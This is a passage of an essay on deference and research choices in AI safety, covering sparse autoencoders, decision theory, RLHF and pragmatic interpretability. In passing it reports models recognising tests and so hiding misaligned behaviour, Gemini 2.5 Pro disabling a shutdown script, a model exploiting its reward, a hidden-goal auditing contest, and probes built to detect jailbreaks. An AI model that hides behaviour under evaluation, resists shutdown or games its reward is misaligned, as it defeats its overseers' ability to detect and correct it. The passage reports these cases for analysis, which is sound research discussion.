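Google DeepMind's team now thinks it spent 2024 measuring the wrong things. It had improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team says it learned little in the first six months after Bricken's paper about whether the method would achieve its main aim. It calls these "significant tactical errors".

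### The test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a practical task on which they expected autoencoders to do well. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. A probe that learns superficial clues from its training examples will fail on unfamiliar prompts. The team reasoned that a probe using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on such clues.

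They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and held out 3,850 from other sources for the main test. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team used activations from layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. On unfamiliar prompts, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature separated even the training examples well. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

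Smith and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored up to 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team noticed that one of their features responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too. A commenter objected more fundamentally that the linear probe receives labelled examples of exactly the concept the researchers want, while the autoencoder learns whatever concepts the model uses, and the model's concept of harm may differ a little from the researchers'. The team accepted that this could explain the result, and said they were no longer sure whether even a perfect autoencoder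 should beat the probe. The explanation matters less to someone who wants to catch harmful requests, though, because the autoencoder still did worse at that task.

### A broader set of comparisons

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al.) tested probes on 113 datasets, which reduced the risk that an unlucky choice of task would skew the results. In one dataset, the probe had to decide whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether the second half of a text followed logically from the first.

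The experiment imitated a practitioner with several tools. For each dataset, the team used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its accuracy on new examples. They repeated this with autoencoder probes among the candidates, and any improvement would be the practical benefit of having an autoencoder. They found no consistent benefit, even in difficult conditions where they had expected one.

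One experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The simplest baseline probes read only the activation at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probe combine information from the whole text, it beat these baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, and someone who stopped there could have honestly reported a success. When they let the baseline do the same, the autoencoder probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

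Other groups reported better results for autoencoders. Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic, for example, found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting the misuse of biology. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating such results as contradictions, because the studies used different features, classifiers and baselines.

### Checking the method against random features

The tests on practical tasks could not show whether autoencoders had failed to find a model's real concepts or had found real concepts that were not useful. To tell which, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. Each activation had 100 numbers and contained about 20 of these features on average.

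In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look like a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and one of the other types recovered 3 out of 3,200. The failure is therefore serious, but it depends on the design of the autoencoder.

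The team then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. A restricted version scored about the same as a fully trained autoencoder: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts. If these standard quality scores measured real learning, the restricted versions should have done much worse.

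The closest matches generally came from a partly random version whose feature directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Versions with completely fixed parts were much worse at reconstruction, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.85 for a trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on autoencoders.

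These experiments matter for the history because they did not need a large laboratory. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Earlier researchers had also tested the method on artificial data, but usually with about two features per dimension, whereas this team used 32. A similar test in 2024 could have shown that good reconstruction did not mean the method had found the right features.

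### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers did not know beforehand what they were looking for. Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder, and one of those teams won. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

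This is closer to a real safety problem than classifying headlines, but it was one contest with a few teams. Google DeepMind's team adds that the researchers received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents from the model's training. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, which might not be possible with a model that had acquired a hidden goal by accident.

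Another success came from social science. Researchers gave an autoencoder a set of news headlines and data on how often people clicked on them, and used its features to suggest why some headlines got more clicks. The field has established methods and measures, and according to Nanda, the autoencoder beat those methods and was faster and cheaper.

Peng and colleagues use this division between known and unknown concepts to reconcile the good and bad results. It fits most of the evidence, but they proposed it after seeing many of the results, so new results would test it better than existing ones.

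*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (August 2026) provides one such test in physics. It applied an autoencoder to a model trained on data from a particle detector. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with a score of 0.925, while no single autoencoder feature passed the team's checks for that task. However, the autoencoder separated two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis, another label-free method, had merged. Peng and colleagues would expect this pattern.

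### The method in late 2026

Research on sparse autoencoders has continued, with dozens of new studies in 2026. Google DeepMind's team released a second collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, nine months after moving most of its effort elsewhere. Researchers are still finding faults in how they train autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) concerns the effect of a few extremely large values in a model's activations.

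That study also shows how practice has changed. Its appendix compares the autoencoder probes with a probe on the full activation and one that uses 20 randomly chosen features, the kind of comparisons Casper had to ask for in 2024.

Few people still defend the original hope that autoencoders would make models generally easy to understand. The interpretability researcher Garriga-Alonso (agarriga) is still optimistic and thinks that better engineering or a better theory of how models represent concepts could rescue the method. Nanda considers it a fairly useful tool that is sometimes the right choice. The 2023 bet therefore succeeded to some extent, but much less than its supporters had hoped.

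### The defence of a long shot

Nanda argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that autoencoders deserved a lot of effort because they might have transformed the field. On this view, early supporters did not need to think the method would probably succeed.

Such a bet can still be the better choice after some failures. Suppose, as before, that a year's work has a one-in-ten chance of being worth thirty years of routine research. The bet is better than routine research as long as its chance of success stays above one in thirty, or about 3.3%. Now suppose a transformative method would pass a practical test 60% of the time and a worthless one would pass 40% of the time. One failure lowers the chance of success to 6.9%, a second lowers it to 4.7%, and a third lowers it to 3.2%, so routine research becomes the better choice only after the third failure.

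Smith and colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They found their own result disheartening but not sufficient reason to change course. They changed course after other teams also reported failures in steering models, removing knowledge from them and other kinds of probing. These failures were not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the Google DeepMind study and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper.

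A more decisive test would justify stopping after one failure. If a transformative method would pass 80% of the time and a worthless one only 20%, a single failure lowers the chance of success to 2.7%. The disagreement about whether people should have tested sooner therefore depends on how much one early comparison could have shown. Smith and colleagues say they found it unexpectedly hard to know what to conclude from success or failure on a single task. But they argue that a real breakthrough should not have needed such a long search for a task on which it beat simple methods.

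The value of a test also depends on how many researchers would use the result. In this example, the more decisive test is worth about seven weeks of routine research to one person, which might be barely more than the time needed to run it well. If fifty researchers are about to make the same bet, the test is worth about seven years to them together, and only one of them has to run it. This may help explain why a comparison so valuable to the field took so long to appear.

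Critics can reply that researchers can still check a long shot along the way. Linear probes are much older than this use of autoencoders and need very little compute. Yet the Google DeepMind study came about seventeen months after Bricken's paper and ten after Casper's post. The full study took time because the team had to collect jailbreaks, clean the data and retrain its autoencoders. A rough version with one dataset and one linear probe would have been much quicker, particularly after the release of Gemma Scope.

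The reply is convincing as a criticism of how people worked in 2024, and Google DeepMind's team largely accepts it. It is less convincing against the decision to start, because nobody in late 2023 had evidence that the method would lose to simple probes, and testing whether it worked on large models was a sensible first step. The defence is weakest on the odds of success. Nobody seems to have published an estimate at the time, and Nanda is now much less confident about predicting which sophisticated techniques will matter.

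### What the record shows about prestige

By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda had supervised about 50 junior researchers and was taking on about eight more every six months. Nanda also called working out how to market research a hobby, and admitted to writing the March 2025 report slightly provocatively to help move the field away from autoencoders. A prominent researcher was therefore deliberately trying to influence what others worked on, at least when it came to leaving autoencoders.

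Nobody has published a survey asking researchers why they chose autoencoders, so how far this explains the method's popularity is a matter of inference. agarriga attributes much of the uptake to Nanda's charisma and mentoring, but mentions not having followed the excitement at its peak in 2024, so the claim is closer to an informed impression than to a first-hand account.

Nanda attributes the field's popularity more to the subject itself. In his account, interpretability is fascinating, newcomers can start without much computing power, and good teaching materials are available. It also produces striking examples, which spread on social media without their caveats. All this could have drawn people to autoencoders even if they had no particular respect for Anthropic or Nanda. The two accounts are compatible, since Nanda helped produce both the teaching materials and some of the publicity.

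agarriga also identifies the Google DeepMind report as the apparent turning point, although Casper and others had raised serious doubts before it. One could read this as deference, with people leaving when a famous team told them to. But the report contained new experiments, and its authors had invested heavily in the method and had hoped it would succeed. A negative result from such a team is stronger evidence than the same opinion from a long-standing critic, even for a reader who ignores reputations.

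### Originators, informed adopters and late followers

The originators have the best defence. Cunningham's and Bricken's teams had a theory, a method and results of their own, so they did not depend on anyone's reputation. Anthropic then tested the most obvious doubt, whether the method would scale, within eight months. Critics can fairly fault the company's evidence and publicity, because it published striking examples before practical comparisons, but that does not make its decision to pursue the idea unreasonable. agarriga reports that Sharkey's group later gave up on autoencoders for theoretical reasons, which suggests that at least one originator kept examining the argument for them.

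Among the informed adopters, Google DeepMind's team was reasonable to start work on sparse autoencoders, because it had reproduced early results and had a clear idea of what success would bring. But by its own account, it should have changed its measure of progress sooner. It had the staff and computing power to run a practical comparison in 2024, and a colleague was already arguing for practical tests.

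Marks was an informed adopter who made a different bet. In comments on the March 2025 report, Marks distinguished people who hoped to list everything in a model from those who expected only a rough but useful picture. The disappointing results seriously weakened the first group's case and did much less to weaken the second's. In support, Marks cited dated statements, including one from April 2024 that even a poor understanding of a model might be enough for some safety applications. Few others in this debate have produced such good evidence of what they believed before the results.

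Late followers have the weakest defence if they relied mainly on the method's popularity. By September 2024, a newcomer could read Casper's objections, download Gemma Scope and fit a linear probe in a free online notebook. Nanda advises beginners to do a series of small projects and to treat dropping one after two weeks as a useful lesson. A newcomer who spent those two weeks comparing autoencoders with probes might still have chosen autoencoders, perhaps to look for unknown concepts or because the first results were ambiguous, but could have defended the choice with their own evidence. Anyone who committed a year without making that comparison could cite only the judgement of people who had not yet made a proper one themselves, as Google DeepMind's team later admitted.

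## Decision theory, human feedback and pragmatic interpretability

The evidence about prestige is more direct for decision theory than for sparse autoencoders, because one researcher has said publicly that they worked on decision theory mainly because another person had chosen to. RLHF differs in that companies could see it working in their products. A Google DeepMind team is urging others to take up pragmatic interpretability, and nobody yet knows how that bet will turn out, so researchers who follow can still write down their reasons before the outcome is known.

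### What decision theory might do for alignment

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose between actions. In their best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers a person two boxes, and the person can take both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Yet the money is already in place when the person chooses, so taking both always adds $1,000. The two standard theories disagree about whether to take one box or both.

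An AI program could face such situations more often than a person does, because others can copy it or read its code and so predict it accurately. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did much to popularise concern about AI risk, later developed a variant, functional decision theory, with Nate Soares. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box, because it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of it.

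MIRI did not plan to build an AI that followed one of these theories. Bensinger explains in *Comment on decision theory* that its researchers thought that such puzzles exposed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and that developers who didn't fill those gaps would find it harder to design, inspect and repair advanced AI. In a statement collected in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Yudkowsky expected the benefit to come mainly from posing problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He thought the complicated parts of any solution would not carry over to real AI systems. Sceptics doubted that even the simple parts would help, because the first powerful systems might be messy trained networks that the theory did little to explain.

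Progress has been slow. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out a gap in MIRI's variant. The agent has to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. This is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and Yudkowsky and Soares had not explained how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, which they acknowledged as their main open question. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and knew of no definitive solution to any of its main problems.

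By Yudkowsky's standard, the work is partly a success, since Dai also thinks it uncovered problems that few people had noticed. It has not yet given developers a way to make an AI system safer.

### An admission about motives

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, recalls how a decision theory researcher might have explained their choice of topic in about 2016. The technical answer was that decision theory would show what kinds of agent are possible. This would help explain which agents keep their goals when they change themselves, and so how to set an AI's values. Benson-Tilsen now wishes the researcher had answered "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and had added that they found the subject interesting and knew some mathematics.

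Benson-Tilsen still considers the technical argument true and useful. But if it was not the main reason for the choice, refuting it might not have changed that choice. The argument also made Yudkowsky's judgement look like several independent judgements.

Benson-Tilsen believes that deference of this kind misled the whole field. In this account, people who wanted to reduce the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading others not to build it. Benson-Tilsen proposes that people say when they are deferring, so that critics can argue with Yudkowsky's actual position instead of an apparent consensus.

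Dai replied in the comments that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time. The mistakes included thinking that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe, and overestimating the likely pace of progress, even in decision theory. Dai had argued against these views in posts and comments. Dai thought anyone about to spend a career on AI risk could have become an expert on such questions first. Dai wanted to know why others had missed the mistakes, and suggested that Yudkowsky's reputation or confident writing might be the reason.

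Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take at least a career to master, which was too much to ask of a young person starting out, so some deference was unavoidable. Benson-Tilsen also objected to being cast as a defender of deference, having told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to defer less. In Benson-Tilsen's view, people deferred to Yudkowsky too much, even though Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on AI risk.

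The dates on Dai's old comments show that a newcomer could have read the objections at the time, though not that a newcomer should have found them convincing. Somebody choosing between Dai and Yudkowsky in 2016 would still have needed a way to tell which had better judgement. Dai's objections also concerned strategy and the pace of progress, so they would not necessarily have steered anyone away from decision theory, to which Dai was a leading contributor.

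Later in the exchange, Dai made a more useful distinction, between explaining the considerations that bear on a strategy and choosing a good one. Yudkowsky's essays gave newcomers plenty of evidence that he could explain the considerations. Those who followed his choice of research topic were relying on his ability to choose a good strategy, which they knew much less about.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

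One way to assess someone's judgement is to look at their past predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel did this for Yudkowsky, who by then thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected a small team at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably in about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers having a key insight and building such a system in a basement with little computing power. Modern AI has instead needed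 huge amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance of wanting to correct something in the post. Garfinkel later conceded that the examples did not adequately support the conclusion about deference, because the post had hardly discussed how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's early insights. Garfinkel still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

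Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that those with cleaner records have often made no bold claims. He also argued that deference is useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for settling on exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities.

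Ngo's argument gives some support to someone who took up decision theory because of Yudkowsky, since poor forecasts about dates do not show that he chose bad problems. But this bet also depended on dates, because the theory had to mature before powerful AI arrived. By 2016, anyone could have checked that his main forecasts from 1999 and 2001 had failed. A follower who did might reasonably have studied decision theory for a few months, but had good reason not to rely on his estimates of how much time the field had or how fast it would progress.

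### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

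When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the quantity to maximise, averaged over many answers, is

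score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, an answer with a score of 3 that has become ten times as likely as before is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2.3, or about 1.85. An answer with a score of 2.5 whose likelihood hasn't changed is worth the full 2.5.

The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells an anecdote about an OpenAI model that developers rewarded for positive sentiment. They trained it too hard, and it ended up describing wedding parties whatever the prompt. That reward came from an automatic measure of sentiment, but a model can similarly exploit errors in a reward model built from human choices.

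### Christiano's defence of having worked on it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, he argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that working on it had been a good decision.

Christiano had proposed this general approach in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to at the time thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in the subtler ways it might fail. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences. Building one would show others that the approach was practical and let them study its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would need much of the same machinery.

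This is an originator's defence. Christiano was disagreeing with the majority and gives his own reasons, some of them on record since 2015. He also acknowledges mistakes. His schedule for moving to language models was about 2.5 times too optimistic, and follow-up methods such as debate needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected before they began to work in interesting ways. He therefore takes seriously the objection that researchers could have left RLHF until later and worked in the meantime on something that succeeded with small models.

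### Did it speed up AI or hide its problems?

Critics also argue that RLHF helped start a commercial race. One commenter on Christiano's post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat interface and the stronger underlying model, and thought training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well.

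A comparison of two OpenAI models came close to testing the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the newer model was a real but modest improvement. Another commenter, who had tried the older model and then ChatGPT, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. But the two davinci models may also have differed in their training data, and ChatGPT was a separate product, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

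The disagreement narrowed when Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates cover the whole product, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect.

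Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it accelerated AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would happen eventually. This is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because if safety researchers got a working method two years early, the companies that wanted to sell chatbots also got it two years early.

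Another objection is that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid answers that look bad to people, so the remaining faults may be the ones people cannot see. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or deliberately use weak judges and check their verdicts with stronger ones. That is a good answer for researchers who run such studies, but it is less reassuring about a company that sees its product behaving well and doesn't check for hidden faults.

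### Whether RLHF needs a prestige explanation

Companies had a strong reason to copy OpenAI even if they did not respect its judgement. A commenter cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. A company could also apply RLHF to its own model and ask people which version they preferred. Someone choosing to work on decision theory had no such direct feedback.

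Before ChatGPT, RLHF spread partly through people changing jobs. The critic who made the $10 billion estimate claimed that Anthropic was the only major laboratory besides OpenAI to have set up RLHF, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. This overlooks DeepMind, which used RLHF for its Sparrow chatbot in 2022. But by then Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on applying RLHF to language models, had moved to DeepMind. A method can spread through hiring without deference, as ideas can between universities.

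Prestige could have more influence on whether people count RLHF as progress on alignment. User numbers show that people like the products, but not that a model will behave well when nobody can judge its answers. Christiano warns that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and asks researchers to explain which important failure their work would address. A newcomer who improves RLHF because a leading laboratory calls it alignment research still needs to explain this, and can't just point to ChatGPT's success.

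### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and called on others to join its new approach. Researchers would start from a goal that matters for AGI safety and choose a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. They would try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those failed.

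The team's two main reasons were that progress on reverse engineering had been disappointing and that newer models behaved in ways that made safety problems easier to study directly. Its leading example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because the model could recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method. The subtraction might itself have caused some bad behaviour, but the team thought this unlikely.

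In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team explained this behavior without examining the model's internals. They read its reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

These examples show that simple methods can work, but the team chose them to illustrate its view. We can't infer from them how often pragmatic projects succeed or what the same people would have found by other means. The team also describes a successful exception, a group of five at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey, which follows its curiosity and finds objective tasks useful for checking results but not for guiding the search. The team attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which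 most of its readers lack.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has led to anything that a proxy task can confirm. The written announcement of the pivot allows one extension with a deadline and lists the assumptions behind the advice. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and cares particularly about the possibility of AGI in two to five years. It would still want regular feedback if AGI were 20 years away, but says that people confident that AGI is far off will find its urgency less persuasive. These stated assumptions give a follower reasons to examine, which Yudkowsky's example alone did not give a newcomer in 2016.

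### The case for ambition

Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected effect within a decade. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo fears that people who plan backwards from a useful result will miss the deepest discoveries, and that AI safety researchers may forget that a fundamental understanding of intelligence is possible.

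Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many partial measures together could greatly reduce the risk. Ngo then clarified that the harshest remarks, about a field that had given up, applied mostly to other kinds of safety work. They still disagree about whether engineering without deep understanding can reliably make AI safer. Dai questioned Ngo's position on other grounds, noting that curiosity had also driven much of the research that made AI dangerous.

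The example of Newton and Darwin leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. But the team agrees with Ngo that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. It claims only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because too many people already prefer less pragmatic work. It also admits that it can't easily tell how many people are really attempting ambitious reverse engineering.

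Other researchers soon published defenses of the older aims. David Bau wrote *In Defense of Curiosity*, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after the announcement. As with sparse autoencoders, the case for such a long shot depends on its odds of success, and nobody has good evidence about those odds.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh points out that a method can improve a safety score or correctly explain a model without doing the other. Yogesh expects researchers to favor scores because they are easier to see. Researchers who work with a model's internals would then do extra work and still lose to simpler methods. The team's partial answer is to make understanding the model the task, as in Anthropic's contest to find a model's hidden goal.

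### Early signs from 2026

There is little evidence so far about how many people have answered the team's call. Yogesh reports seeing the pragmatic view more often, but this is one person's impression. Yogesh's example is Natural Language Autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the text could describe things the activations do not contain. Anthropic's researchers had worked pragmatically before the team's announcement, so the method may not be a response to it.

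Ambitious interpretability work has also continued. In January 2026, *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. Nobody seems to have compared the results of similar teams using the ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

Some people had already reached the team's conclusion independently. Daniel Tan, the junior researcher who left mechanistic interpretability in 2024, commented that the announcement set out in detail a case Tan had struggled to make concrete a year earlier. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Anthropic's Chris Olah. Hendrycks could point to a 2021 list of important safety problems that deliberately left interpretability out. The list's date is evidence that this claim was not just hindsight, but leaving a topic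 off a list does not show how likely Hendrycks thought it was to fail.

Hendrycks's complaint could also apply to the new approach. A researcher who joined the autoencoder boom because of one famous team, and now switches to pragmatic interpretability because of another, is still relying on other people's judgement.

### What a follower should write down now

In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen suggests ways to be open about deference, such as naming the person one defers to and saying what would make one stop. A researcher about to follow Google DeepMind's advice could write this down in a short, dated note.

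| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement the choice relies on | Google DeepMind's announcement, and a mentor who agrees with it |
| Evidence gathered independently | A two-day trial in which a simple prompt found one of three hidden goals |
| Chance of a useful result within a year, ignoring the endorsement | 30% |
| The same chance, counting the endorsement | 55% |
| What would reduce trust in the team | Its own projects do no better than matched curiosity-driven ones |
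| When to stop | After two weeks without a result on the proxy task, or four with an extension |

The two probabilities show how much the endorsement mattered. Going from 30% to 55% changes the odds from 3:7 to 11:9, which multiplies them by about 2.9. In the cascade model, that is how much weight a researcher should give to a source that is right 74% of the time. A critic could then ask why the researcher thought the team was that reliable. The record would also help other people avoid double counting, since they could see that the researcher's own evidence supported only 30%.

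The record should define a "useful result" clearly enough for others to judge, and the researcher should send it to a mentor or post it publicly, because a private note is easy to discard if it becomes embarrassing. Even a public record could not prove that the estimates were sensible, since a project with a 55% chance of success often fails. But if many followers kept such records, a mentoring programme could check whether projects given a 55% chance succeeded about that often.

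Some researchers may hesitate to admit that they are following someone. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay worried that people who cite only a leader would stop offering arguments that others could test. In response, Benson-Tilsen suggested giving both the actual cause of the belief and the best argument for it. Supervisors could make the admission easier by treating an honest "my mentor recommended it" as a respectable entry.

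### Why these accounts need checking

We know about these cases because someone chose to write about them. People who followed a famous researcher into a successful method have little reason to publish an essay about deference, and many who followed one into a failure move on without writing about it. Garfinkel's list has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it consists of the examples that came to mind. Such accounts can show that deference happened and how it worked, but not how common it is or how often it leads to bad choices.

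Benson-Tilsen's memory may also be unreliable, since the 2025 explanation is of a choice from around 2016. The admission is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but it also supports the essay's argument. Someone who has become disappointed with a research topic may remember the technical reasons as less important than they were. Emails or a research proposal from the time could show whether Yudkowsky's example came first.

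Most of the writers also had something to gain. Christiano was answering the charge that he had helped cause a dangerous race. Dai and Hendrycks were reminding readers that they had been right early, and Google DeepMind's team wanted others to join it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai complains that early AI safety researchers have often changed their minds without publicly admitting their mistakes, which makes it easier for others to repeat them. But even people who try to be candid can overlook what influenced them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo admits that he joined an alignment organisation without thinking carefully enough about how the job might go wrong, despite often writing about how incentives distort people's thinking.

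## Whether following a respected consensus justifies a bet

Someone who openly followed a famous laboratory still has to explain why that was a good enough reason to spend a year on its method. On the closely related question of belief, many philosophers think a person can be justified, within limits, in believing something only because better-informed people believe it. But a research bet is also an action, and a field can gain from having people work on methods that hardly anyone considers the most promising.

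### Reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if they could never gather or understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learnt more.

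On this view, people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves in fields where they are laypeople end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Laypeople may raise objections, but they should let experts decide whether those are good. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

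This seems to help the junior researcher who trusted a laboratory, but Hardwig requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself. The layperson has evidence that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, but that evidence adds nothing to the case for the claim.

The defence depends on which claim the researcher took on trust. By the end of 2023, two teams had evidence that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in small models, and a newcomer could rationally take their word for it. But nobody had good evidence that autoencoders would beat simpler methods on practical tasks, so the laboratory's apparent belief that they would gave a newcomer little reason to believe it too.

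Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is hiding a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter less to fellow experts, who can test the argument directly. A layperson who cannot rank disagreeing experts should suspend belief or admit to choosing on nonrational grounds.

Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and had no hope of checking relativity theory. The junior researcher was in a better position, because anyone who can spend a year training autoencoders can learn to train a linear probe. The argument for leaving a question to experts is much weaker when a newcomer can investigate it.

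### Choosing whom to trust

A newcomer also needs a way to tell which experts deserve trust. Philosophers who study this problem suggest judging each expert by how well they answer the others' arguments, what outside experts think of them, whether they have interests or biases, how often they have been right before and how many other experts agree with them.

Past success is especially useful evidence of expertise because a novice can sometimes check it without understanding the expert's reasoning. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. But alignment researchers have few such results, since most of their methods are new and hard to evaluate. A newcomer may therefore rely more on agreement among experts, which can mislead if the experts are copying one another.

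Suppose a leading researcher supports a method and a follower then supports it too. The follower's support multiplies the odds that the method is good by

P(follower supports it | leader supports it and it is good) / P(follower supports it | leader supports it and it is bad).

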